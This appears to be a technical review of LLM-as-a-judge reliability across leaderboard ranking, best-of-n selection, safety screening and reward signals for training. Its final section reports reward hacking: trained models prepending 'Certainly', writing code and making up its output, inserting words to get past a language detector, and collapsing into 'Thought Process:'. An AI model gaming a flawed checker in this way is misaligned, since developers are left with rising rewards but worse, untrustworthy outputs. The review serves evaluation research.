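If two models are close enough in quality, a judge may rank them differently from one run to the next. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges evaluate the same answers from ten models ten times. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, the judges compared each answer with a fixed opponent's answer, and on MT-Bench they gave scores from 1 to 10. Ayyagari kept each judge's version fixed and set its temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. Many researchers expect identical verdicts under these conditions.

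| Judge | Chance that two runs give different verdicts on an item: Arena-Hard | The same: AlpacaEval | Neighbours in the ranking too close to separate: Arena-Hard | The same: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | not completed | 7 of 9 | not completed |

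Most of these changes averaged out. Gemini picked the same top model, the same top three and the same top five in all ten runs. Rankings were less stable when models were nearly tied. On AlpacaEval, two Llama models had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, and Gemini reversed their order in four of the ten runs. Haiku almost never changed a verdict, but the set of models in its top five on Arena-Hard differed in at least 36% of pairs of runs because two models were nearly tied for fifth place.

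The last two columns of the table measure what Ayyagari calls the noise floor. The calculation draws a new set of prompts at random from the original set, picks one of the ten verdicts for each prompt and ranks the models again. If the higher of two neighbouring models stays ahead in fewer than 95% of 20,000 repetitions, the benchmark can't separate them. By this test, Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking establishes the order of only three of its nine pairs of neighbours.

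The limit comes mostly from the choice of prompts and would be nearly the same for a perfectly consistent judge. When Ayyagari averaged the ten verdicts on each prompt, which removes most of the judge's inconsistency, the count stayed the same in six of the seven combinations of judge and benchmark and fell by one in the seventh. The count also depends on how close the ten models are in quality, and it would be higher if they were nearly equal.

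Changing the judge affected the rankings more on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval. The τ between two judges' rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.87 on Arena-Hard and from 0.87 to 0.96 on AlpacaEval. Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 had the τ of 0.42. They ordered about 13 of the 45 pairs of models differently, mostly in the middle of the ranking, where the models are close. The benchmarks differ partly because Sonnet 4.6, which produced the lowest values on Arena-Hard, never finished AlpacaEval. Among the other three judges, the Arena-Hard range is 0.64 to 0.87. A length limit also cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, and judges may differ in how they treat unfinished answers.

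Ayyagari also listed 15 orderings one might expect, mostly based on how companies position their own models. Gemini reproduced 12 of them in all ten runs, but only eight held for every judge in every run. The study has no human judgments, so it can't show which judge is right when judges disagree.

### From flipped verdicts to swapped neighbours

Yagubyan found that judges departed from their own majority verdict 13.6% of the time, and describes this as a noise budget. On a benchmark of 100 questions with one verdict each, about 13.6 outcomes would differ from the judge's majority verdict. Yagubyan argues that this is enough to reverse the order of neighbouring models up to ten points apart with some regularity.

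A rough calculation shows how often random flips in a judge's verdicts would reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the judge's settled verdicts favour A on 55 questions and B on 45, and each verdict flips independently with a probability of 13.6%. On average, A loses 7.5 wins and gains 6.1, so its expected total drops only to 53.6. But the standard deviation across runs is about 3.4, and B comes out ahead in about 11% of them. With a settled result of 52 to 48, B comes out ahead in about 28% of runs, and with 60 to 40, in about 1%. Because flips in opposite directions cancel, the noise matters less for most pairs than the 13.6% flip rate suggests, but it is a serious problem for close ones.

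The 13.6% rate comes from only 29 deliberately hard items, with the judges at their default temperature. At temperature zero, the two judges' rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. At a rate midway between those two, the 52-to-48 result would still reverse in about 15% of runs.

Rerunning a judge with the same instructions also can't show how much its verdicts depend on their wording. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in five of 20 cases (ten questions for each of two judges). A leaderboard uses one wording throughout, so a lead of a point or two may result from that wording and still reappear in every run.

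### Why accuracy matters more as systems converge

A judge with mediocre accuracy can rank systems well when they differ greatly in quality, because its errors don't reverse large leads, though they may reverse small ones. The table shows the probability that a judge with purely random errors ranks the better of two systems first after 500 comparisons, the size of Arena-Hard.

| Share of prompts on which people prefer the better system | Judge with 70% accuracy | Judge with 90% accuracy | Error-free labels |
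|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 55% | 81% | 96% | 99% |
| 52% | 64% | 76% | 81% |

When people prefer one system to another on 60% of prompts or more, there is little reason to pay for the more accurate judge. At 55%, the less accurate judge gets the order wrong almost five times as often as the more accurate one. At 52%, even error-free labels give the wrong order about one time in five, so a leaderboard of systems this close in quality needs many more prompts as well as a better judge.

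High judge accuracy also limits how much a bias towards one system can distort its win rate, whereas adding prompts does not. This matters most when comparing systems of similar quality, and Brocai and Becker expect such comparisons to become more important as leading models converge.

However, the accuracy figure has to come from comparing answers by similarly strong systems. Easy comparisons inflate average accuracy just as they inflate τ, so a judge could score 85% on a mixed set while doing no better than chance when comparing answers from two leading models.

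### What a leaderboard should report

A leaderboard should give an interval for the difference between two models, not just for each model's score. Because all the models answer the same prompts, the difference between two of them is usually more certain than their separate intervals suggest. Ayyagari notes that readers who check whether separate intervals overlap will therefore see too many ties. Comparing each model with the fixed opponent causes the opposite mistake of seeing too few ties. Models that beat the opponent 80% and 78% of the time are both clearly better than it, but the benchmark may not show which of them is better.

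If the interval for the difference includes zero, the leaderboard should present the two models as tied. These ties don't always sort models into separate groups, because model A may be tied with B, and B with C, while A is clearly ahead of C. Giving each model a range of possible ranks, such as third to sixth, avoids this problem.

Ayyagari also recommends running each judge at least five times and including results from judges in two families. The second recommendation seems more valuable, because judges disagreed widely on Arena-Hard, whereas removing run-to-run noise separated at most one more pair of neighbouring models. A few repeats on a sample of prompts would be enough to report how often the judge's verdict changes between runs, and the rest of the money could go towards new prompts.

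None of these intervals allows for the judge's bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports experiments in which 90% intervals calculated directly from a judge's verdicts never contained the true value when the bias was large. Three methods corrected for the bias using labels for a tenth of the data, and their intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time. But these intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, far too wide to separate neighbours on a leaderboard. A larger labelled sample would narrow them.

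Until someone collects enough human labels for that, a leaderboard can at least group pairs of models by score difference and publish how often its judge has ordered the pairs in each group the same way people did, as Deutsch and colleagues recommend for metrics. It would also give the number of pairs in each group. For the judge that flips coins among the top five, this would replace the single τ of 0.78 with 100% agreement on 35 pairs and about 50% on the ten that decide which model is best.

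## What must a judge get right when each verdict is acted on alone?

A leaderboard adds up hundreds of verdicts, so an error in a system's favour can offset an error against it. Best-of-n selection and screening act on each verdict separately, so a correct verdict on one request can't make up for a wrong one on another. In selection, a wrong verdict means the user gets a worse answer than another the system had already written. In screening, it blocks a harmless answer or lets a harmful one through.

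### Choosing one of four answers

Landesberg tested selection on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four candidate answers. Two came from Llama-3.3-70B with its usual instructions, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring answer was selected, with ties broken at random.

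The judge picked the best answer on 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for a random pick. Missing the best answer costs little if the runner-up is almost as good, so Landesberg also calculates the recovery rate:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks),

where each quality is an average over all prompts. Recovery was 21.0%, so the judge captured about a fifth of what a perfect choice would have gained.

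Landesberg measures quality by a reference score that came with the data, and takes that score as given. These scores may not come from people. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used Chatbot Arena prompts and the same systems, and its reference scores came from the version of GPT-5 that is the judge in Landesberg's later study. If Landesberg reused those scores, the results compare two sets of AI scores and show only indirectly how well a judge picks the answers people prefer.

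### The part of a score that affects the choice

The pooled correlation between the judge's scores and the reference was 0.47, which many developers would accept. To see why selection still went badly, split each score into a prompt effect and an answer effect. If xᵢⱼ is the judge's score for answer i to prompt j, then

xᵢⱼ = aⱼ + bᵢⱼ,

where aⱼ is the average score of all the answers to that prompt and bᵢⱼ is how far answer i lies above or below it. The choice between answers i and k depends on

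xᵢⱼ − xₖⱼ = bᵢⱼ − bₖⱼ.

The prompt effect drops out, as it also does in training methods that compare answers to the same prompt. The pooled correlation, however, includes both effects:

r(pooled) = √(Pₓ P_z) · r(prompt effects) + √(Wₓ W_z) · r(answer effects).

Pₓ and P_z are the shares of variance in the judge's and the reference scores that lie between prompts, and Wₓ and W_z are the shares within prompts. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the judge's variance and 81% of the reference variance lie between prompts, because some prompts get poor answers from every system. The two weights are therefore about 0.77 and 0.22.

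The correlation between answer effects (Landesberg's within-prompt correlation) was 0.27, and it contributes only about 0.06 of the pooled correlation of 0.47. A judge that ordered the answers to each prompt at random could still reach a pooled correlation of about 0.41, and one whose answer effects matched the reference perfectly would reach only 0.63.

The gap is smaller when less of the variance in the reference lies between prompts. Landesberg also used 512 maths problems where the reference is whether an answer is correct, so its origin is not in doubt. Only 30% of the reference variance in this set lies between problems. The pooled correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was about 30%.

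If both sets of scores are normally distributed within a prompt, with no ties, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, ρ. An answer that the judge places s standard deviations above the prompt's average is, on average, ρs standard deviations above it in quality. The judge's top answer therefore has, on average, a fraction ρ of the best answer's lead over the prompt's average. This predicts a recovery of 27% in the main test, six points more than the judge achieved. Landesberg attributes the shortfall to ties and to departures from the normal distribution.

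Five other judges scored the answers to a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The pooled correlation is higher for every judge. GPT-5.2's lead may partly reflect its relationship to GPT-5, if the reference scores did come from that model. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because any increasing function leaves the same answer on top. When Landesberg fitted such a function to each judge's scores, the pooled correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery barely changed.

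A judge this weak at selection can still rank systems. Landesberg and Narayan found that raw scores from the small model GPT-4.1-nano put 91% of pairs of systems in the reference order, on average over many samples. In a separate test by Landesberg, which used GPT-5.2's scores as the reference, the same judge's recovery was 2%. The ranking task was fairly easy, since one of the five systems gave deliberately bad answers. Such answers can also make a judge look better at selection. Adding them to Landesberg's main test raised the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, though the judge was no better at telling the other four answers apart.

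### Ties from coarse scores

GPT-5 could have used 101 scores but used only about 20. As a result, 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied, compared with 16% in the reference. When the judge's scores differed, the better answer got the higher score 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as half right lowers that figure to 55.2%, which is closer to what a user of the judge would experience.

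The scoring format largely determines how common ties are. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score the same 15,406 answers in several formats. When the judges could only accept or reject, at least two answers shared the top score on 77–78% of prompts. With scores from 0 to 100, this happened on 40–47%. The judges used only 33 to 37 of the values on the 0–100 scale, mostly multiples of five, so their scores were about as informative as a scale with 7 to 12 equally used levels.

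Gondara and colleagues also show that choosing a judge's output format by τ_b, the variant of Kendall's τ that discounts ties, can lead to the wrong format for selecting the best answer. Suppose the true order of three answers is a, b, c, and a judge accepts a and b and rejects c. Then τ_b is about 0.82, but a random choice between the accepted answers finds the best one only half the time. Accept-or-reject had the highest τ_b of any format for two of the three judges. For one of those two, however, it was the format whose top-scored answer least often matched the best answer in the reference (here, scores from GPT-4).

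A judge can give two responses the same score even when its underlying probabilities favor one of them. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score, and the usual procedure keeps only the most probable one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared this with averaging all the scores, weighted by their probabilities. With the usual procedure, GPT-4o gave equal scores to 17% of pairs on a 9-point scale and 20% on a 99-point scale, so a finer scale didn't reduce ties. The weighted average put 72–73% of those tied pairs in the right order.

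Breaking ties is not enough if the judge can't tell which answer is better. On a sample of 500 prompts, Landesberg found that at least two answers shared GPT-5's top score 99% of the time. Averaging five scores per answer cut this to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. *V₁*, a 2026 paper on how models check their own work, describes a programming problem with 16 candidate solutions, 12 of which received 10 out of 10. The selected program passed the examples in the problem but was too slow for large inputs.

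### Comparing answers directly

If coarse scores hide real differences between answers, asking the judge which of two answers is better may reveal them. Landesberg tried both scoring and direct comparison with GPT-5 on the same 7,000 pairs.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Right when the judge names a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Right, with ties counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
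| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from pairs that GPT-5 had scored equally. The reference favoured one answer in 3,662 of these pairs. When GPT-5 compared the two answers directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these cases, with an accuracy of 78.5%, so it could usually detect a difference that its scores didn't show.

The 61.2% does not apply directly to a choice among four answers, because the best answer must beat three others instead of one. If each comparison were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the best answer would win all three only 51% of the time. About 500 of the 7,000 pairs also compare an ordinary answer with a deliberately bad one. These pairs are easy to judge and raise the average.

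Landesberg's results for four candidates conflict. On 3,741 prompts, combining the available comparisons raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but hardly any of these prompts had all six comparisons. In two smaller tests that included all six, comparisons did worse than scores, with recovery falling from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. These samples are small, and GPT-5's recovery from scores alone is so far above the 21.0% in the main test that the two figures can hardly be measuring the same thing. A developer would have to test both methods with the number of candidates the product will use.

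### Ten answers from one model

Most products that use best-of-n selection draw all the candidates from the same model. This can make the choice harder, since a judge can't rely on differences in style between models. Landesberg's only test with candidates from a single model had 24 prompts, and recovery was 2.2%.

Much larger tests come from JETTS, a benchmark that Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*. Eight models each wrote ten answers to maths problems, programming tasks or general instructions. One of the ten was the greedy answer, which a model produces by choosing the most probable next token at every step, and the other nine were random samples. Ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters then chose among them. JETTS measures

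helpfulness = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of greedy answers) / (quality of the best answers − quality of greedy answers).

Helpfulness is a stricter test than recovery because it compares a judge's choices with the greedy answer, which needs no judge and is usually better than a random sample. Random choice had an average helpfulness of −0.193. The best of the ten judges, Skywork-Critic 70B, reached 0.177, which corresponds to a recovery of roughly 31% when measured from random choice. Four judges scored below zero, so their users would have done better to take the greedy answer.

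Judges helped most with general instructions and somewhat with maths, but none reliably improved the programs. On two sets of maths problems, taking the most common final answer was hard to beat. Direct comparisons usually worked better than ratings from 1 to 5, though comparing all pairs of ten answers takes 45 verdicts. The ratings were too generous, and some judges regularly gave all ten answers the same high mark. The result could then be anywhere from very poor to nearly perfect, depending on which top-rated answer the tie-break selected.

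Zhou and colleagues also show how a standard accuracy test can mislead someone choosing a judge for this purpose. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-Critic score only about four points apart on RewardBench. But in selection, the smaller version had a helpfulness of 0.039, less than a quarter of the larger one's. RewardBench pairs answers from different models, so a judge can often identify the better answer by its style.

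### More candidates and repeated scoring

Generating more candidates makes a good answer more likely to be among them, but it also increases the potential loss from a wrong choice. In the simple model above, recovery equals ρ for any number of candidates, but the best answer's lead over the average grows as candidates are added, so the part of that lead that the judge misses grows too. At ρ = 0.27, the average loss is 0.75 standard deviations with four candidates and 1.29 with 16.

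Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, tested selection from 128 candidates. Two open models solved maths, programming and logic problems and then judged their own solutions. For each pair of a right and a wrong solution, let p be the probability that the judge scores the wrong one at least as high. This error rate splits into two parts:

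p = p² + p(1 − p).

The first part is the squared bias, and the second is the variance, which reflects how much the order changes between runs. If the judge averages more and more scores for each solution, p moves towards 0 when the average scores put the solutions in the right order and towards 1 when they put them in the wrong order. The variance disappears in both cases, but averaging does not remove a consistent error in the order.

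In the experiments, variance generally kept falling as the models did more judging, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that, with enough repetition, bias would account for 91–99% of the remaining error. Scoring solutions together in random groups of four worked better than scoring them separately, and raised the best accuracy on maths and logic problems by 2 to 7 points over the strongest earlier method. Even so, the share of problems where the chosen solution was right was, on average, 14.3 percentage points lower than the share where at least one of the 128 solutions was right.

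### Flagging rare violations

A judge that screens single answers has no rival answers to compare them with, so it needs a fixed standard that works across prompts. Violations are also rare, which makes screening harder. Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations and clears 90% of safe answers. Model X violates a rule in 1% of its answers and model Y in 3%.

| Per 10,000 answers | Model X | Model Y |
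|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100 | 300 |
| Violations flagged | 90 | 270 |
| Safe answers flagged | 990 | 970 |
| All flags | 1,080 | 1,240 |
| Share of flags that are violations | 8.3% | 21.8% |

The flag rates are 10.8% and 12.4%, so the judge correctly ranks X as the safer model. It needs a large sample to do so, because its errors shrink the difference from 2 points to 1.6 and false alarms add noise. For two rates m₁ and m₂ to lie 1.96 standard errors apart, each model must give

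n = 1.96² · [m₁(1 − m₁) + m₂(1 − m₂)] / (m₁ − m₂)²

answers. That is about 3,080 answers per model with this judge and about 375 with perfect labels. A researcher comparing the models can probably afford the difference.

Anyone who acts on individual flags is much worse off. A reviewer of X's flagged answers reads 11 safe ones for every violation. If the judge blocks answers automatically, it withholds a tenth of X's safe answers to stop 90 violations per 10,000 answers. The judge is 90% accurate on both models, but a judge that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate on X. Cohen's κ reflects the problem better, at 0.14 for X and 0.32 for Y, although the judge's two error rates are the same on both models.

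The share of flags that are right follows from a simple rule. If v is the share of answers that violate, t the share of violations caught and f the share of safe answers flagged, then

(right flags) / (false flags) = v/(1 − v) · t/f.

The judge in the example has a t/f of 9, but t/f would have to be 99 for half of X's flags to be right. At that ratio, a judge that catches 90% of violations could flag only about 0.9% of safe answers. When violations are rare, lowering f usually helps more than raising t. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for faulty citations, Gemini 2.5 Flash catches fewer faulty citations than GPT-5.1 but raises far fewer false alarms. If 2% of citations are faulty, 9.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's flags would be right, compared with only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's. By the rule above, their t/f values are about 5 and 2.

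### Error rates of judges used as screens

Judges differ in which kind of error they make more often. *UDHRBench* (2026), which concerns human rights, found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. Fanar missed violations 14 to 20 times as often when its instructions contained no examples. Another judge mostly made the opposite error. Two judges with similar accuracy could therefore cause very different problems when used to screen answers.

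Accuracy also varies with the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges were less reliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance than on explicit harms such as violence. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared several safety judges' verdicts on answers to Chinese prompts with reference labels. An AI model had helped produce the labels, and experts had checked samples of them. When the researchers reworked the prompts, disagreement with the labels rose in 45 of 49 combinations of judge and subject. A judge can therefore have an acceptable average error rate and still screen very poorly on a particular subject.

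*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) provides the clearest contrast between ranking systems and screening answers. It studied whether giving an AI agent a memory of earlier tasks makes the agent less safe. Claude Sonnet 3.5 judged the answers the agent gave to 855 requests with and without the memory, and a human annotator labelled the same answers.

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
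| Unsafe according to the annotator | 9.7% | 20.7% |
| Unsafe according to the judge | 13.3% | 33.6% |
| Unsafe answers that the judge missed | 4 of 83 | 2 of 177 |
| Safe answers that the judge flagged | 35 of 772 | 112 of 678 |
| Share of flags that were right | 69% | 61% |

The judge correctly found that memory made the agent less safe. But its estimate of the effect was nearly twice the true size, because its false alarm rate rose from 4.5% without memory to 16.5% with it. Nearly four in ten of its flags on the agent with memory were wrong, even though unsafe answers were common in this test.

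With real users, violations are usually much rarer. MagicSchool, whose AI tools serve millions of teachers and students, uses AI judges to find faulty answers for its staff to review. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that the company's judges marked about 140,000 answers as faulty in six months, and that a second AI judge disagreed with 94% of those verdicts. On 2,482 artificial test cases, 21 judges raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 were correct.

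The company then rewrote the judges' instructions to reserve failure for clear and serious faults, chose a suitable model for each judge, and had many of the judges assess an answer up to five times. An answer now fails only if every run fails it. On the same cases, 43 of the new set-up's 88 flags were correct, which raised the share of correct flags from 0.6% to 49%. However, the reviewers checked the two sets of flags in different ways, and the company had tuned the judges on these cases.

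Requiring several runs to agree before an answer is flagged greatly reduces false alarms if the runs' errors are independent. With three runs of the judge in the example, the false alarm rate would fall from 10% to 0.1%, and 88% of model X's flags would be right. The judge would also miss 27% of violations instead of 10%. Both changes are likely to be smaller in practice, because a judge tends to repeat its errors. The new set-up at MagicSchool caught all 570 severe failures that the company had written as a check, but Rohlfs and colleagues did not measure how many milder ones it misses. They consider the trade-off reasonable for a queue that staff read later, but unsuitable for moderation that acts immediately, because one lenient run would be enough to let a harmful answer through.

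## What must a judge get right when its verdicts train a model?

In training, each verdict changes the model slightly, and thousands of these changes add up. Random errors can therefore cancel out, as they do on a leaderboard. But a leaderboard combines verdicts on answers from the same system, whereas training combines verdicts on answers that share a feature, such as a method, a format or an opening phrase. If a judge overrates one of these features, the model learns to produce it, even if the judge is right about most answers.

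### From a verdict to an update

Verdicts commonly enter training in one of two ways. In the first, the judge compares two answers to the same prompt, and developers label one "chosen" and the other "rejected". They then train a reward model on many such pairs. In the standard method, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) set out in *RewardBench 2*, training adjusts the reward model's scores r to minimise the average of

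log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model applied to answers instead of systems. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change the result.

In the second, the model in training writes a group of answers to one prompt, and a judge or reward model scores each of them. GRPO turns each score rᵢ into an advantage,

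Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation),

and makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. If four answers score 40, 60, 60 and 80, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. A judge that gives every answer 15 points more produces exactly the same advantages, because the mean also rises by 15 and the standard deviation doesn't change.

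A judge can therefore be far too harsh on some prompts and far too generous on others without affecting training, so Landesberg's within-prompt correlation is a better guide here than the pooled one.

Some of the favouritism that reverses leaderboards also cancels out during training. If a judge gives every answer from its own model family the same bonus, the bonus cancels when all the answers in a group come from one model, but not in preference pairs whose answers come from different models.

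### Random errors slow training down

A common view is that training needs a judge with high instance-level accuracy, because the model learns from single verdicts. To test it, take a judge that passes or fails each answer, and suppose that only correctness affects an answer's chance of passing. Let TPR be its true positive rate (q₁ in the earlier formulas) and FPR its false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it passes (1 − q₀). If a way of answering is right with probability c, its expected reward is

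TPR · c + FPR · (1 − c) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · c.

This is the formula for a system's measured accuracy, with ways of answering in place of systems. The first term is the same for all of them, so it drops out, leaving c multiplied by J, Fiedler's name for TPR − FPR. As long as J is positive, random errors shrink the differences in reward between ways of answering but don't reverse them.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) apply this to a whole GRPO training run in *Rate or Fate?* In their idealised model, the share of wrong answers falls to zero if J is positive, rises to 100% if J is negative, and stays the same on average if J is zero. As long as J is positive, noise slows training but doesn't change the end result. A J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps compared with an error-free judge. If right and wrong answers are equally common, a judge with that J is only 75% accurate. Rad and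 colleagues also trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Python tasks, adding artificial errors to the rewards. The model's accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as the theory predicts.

Actual training runs end after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning can mean a worse model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports the final scores from this experiment. With a J of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were right answers rejected and 14.6 when most were wrong answers accepted, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

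Other experiments found a smaller loss. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on 374 short programming problems. They used unit tests as the reference and inverted every test result in a randomly chosen share p of groups. This multiplies the expected advantage by 1 − 2p, the same factor by which random errors shrink a lead on a leaderboard. With p up to 20%, the model's score on 90 other problems stayed within about one point of the 89.0 it reached with clean rewards. At 30% the score fell by two points, and from 40% it fell sharply. The confidence intervals allow larger losses, of up to 2.9 points at 20%.

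Inverting the verdicts on a whole group is a mild error, however. If all the answers in a group are equally good, they stay tied after the inversion and the model learns nothing false from them, whereas errors on individual answers create differences where none exist. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 89.1 when whole groups were inverted and 86.4 when answers were inverted individually, compared with 90.0 without errors. The 86.4 comes from only two runs.

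Tolerance of wrong rewards also depends on the model being trained. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a set of maths problems when the rewards for 40% of the questions were inverted, and 76% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were inverted. In another study, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. A judge doesn't always need to be highly accurate, but a developer can't assume that a given model will tolerate random errors well.

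Real judges' errors aren't random. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The trained model's best score was 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Each figure comes from a single run. The two judges also differ in both how often they err and what kinds of errors they make, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

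### A phrase that always passes

The derivation assumed that only correctness affects an answer's chance of passing. Suppose that half of a model's answers are right and that the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2. It agrees with the human reference on 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 85% of answers. Now suppose that 5% of the wrong answers contain a phrase that always makes the judge pass them. The FPR rises to 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.24, but this flaw lowers agreement only to 83% and J only from 0.70 to 0.66.

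This matters a great deal in training, because a wrong answer with the phrase gets an average reward of 1, while a right answer gets 0.9 and an ordinary wrong answer 0.2. The table uses an idealised update rule that Rad and colleagues also discuss. In each round, the rule multiplies the share of each kind of answer by the exponential of its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

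| Rounds of training | Right answers, judge without the flaw | Right answers, judge with the flaw | Wrong answers with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 97% | 90% | 7% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 88% | 12% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 12% | 88% |

At first, training with the flawed judge seems to work, and accuracy rises to about 90%. Then the phrase comes to dominate the model's answers. The average reward keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only the reward would see no problem. The judge agreed with the human reference on 83% of answers before training, but on about 11% by round 50.

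The table treats right answers and answers with the phrase as separate kinds, but a real model can also learn to add a phrase to right answers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) show in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* how much this matters. They trained two small open models to add and subtract decimal numbers, and added artificial flaws to a perfect checker.

Random errors in the checker mostly delayed learning, as did flaws that made it reject right answers. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to get past the language detector by inserting repeated English words.

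Checker flaws that let wrong answers pass did lasting damage. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model reached 85.6% accuracy with the perfect checker, but only 64.3% when the checker passed any answer containing "Certainly", and 0.6% when the word was "python". With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start of its answers and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly, but once nearly every answer passed, it had little left to learn from. With "python", it stopped doing the arithmetic and instead wrote code and made up the output.

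Egashira and colleagues then tried many three-word phrases, comparing how common each was before training with how good the answers containing it were. Common phrases caused collapse when they went with bad answers and made accuracy level off too early when they went with good ones. Rare phrases that went with bad answers usually died out. The phrase in the worked example is rare but survives because the judge also rejects 10% of right answers, so using the phrase earns more reward than answering correctly.

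A checker's error rate before training does not predict these outcomes well. One flawed checker passed any number close enough to the right sum, whether too high or too low. When Egashira and colleagues changed it to tolerate misses in only one direction, it made fewer errors at the start, but training against it produced worse models, probably because it pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

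AI judges have similar flaws. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of a model's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept. With another judge, five of ten runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A judge can also become less reliable as the model improves. One judge rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

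### Accurate scores that barely differ

Even a judge that ranks every answer correctly can be of little use for training if its scores are too close together. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward variance, or how widely a reward model's scores vary across the answers that the model in training is likely to give to a prompt. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of this variance. If the variance falls to an eighth of its original value, this minimum time doubles, however accurate the reward model is.

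In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgment as the true reward. They trained five smaller reward models on its preferences, using different mixtures of answers from Pythia-2.8B, the model to be trained, and from other models. They made a sixth by keeping the true reward's ranking of answers but moving its scores closer together, and put all the scores on a common scale.

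| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% Pythia's answers | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect order, scores squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

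Across these six, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true reward after one pass through the training prompts. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on Pythia's answers and −0.51 for accuracy on other models' answers. The perfectly accurate but squeezed model trained Pythia much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes, one imperfect reward model even worked better than the true reward. But with longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner, and the true reward could start to fall.

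The negative correlation for accuracy on Pythia's answers depends on the artificial sixth model. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on those answers rise together, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped. It does show that accuracy on other models' answers can mislead. Of these five reward models, the one most accurate on other models' answers was the worst at ordering Pythia's.

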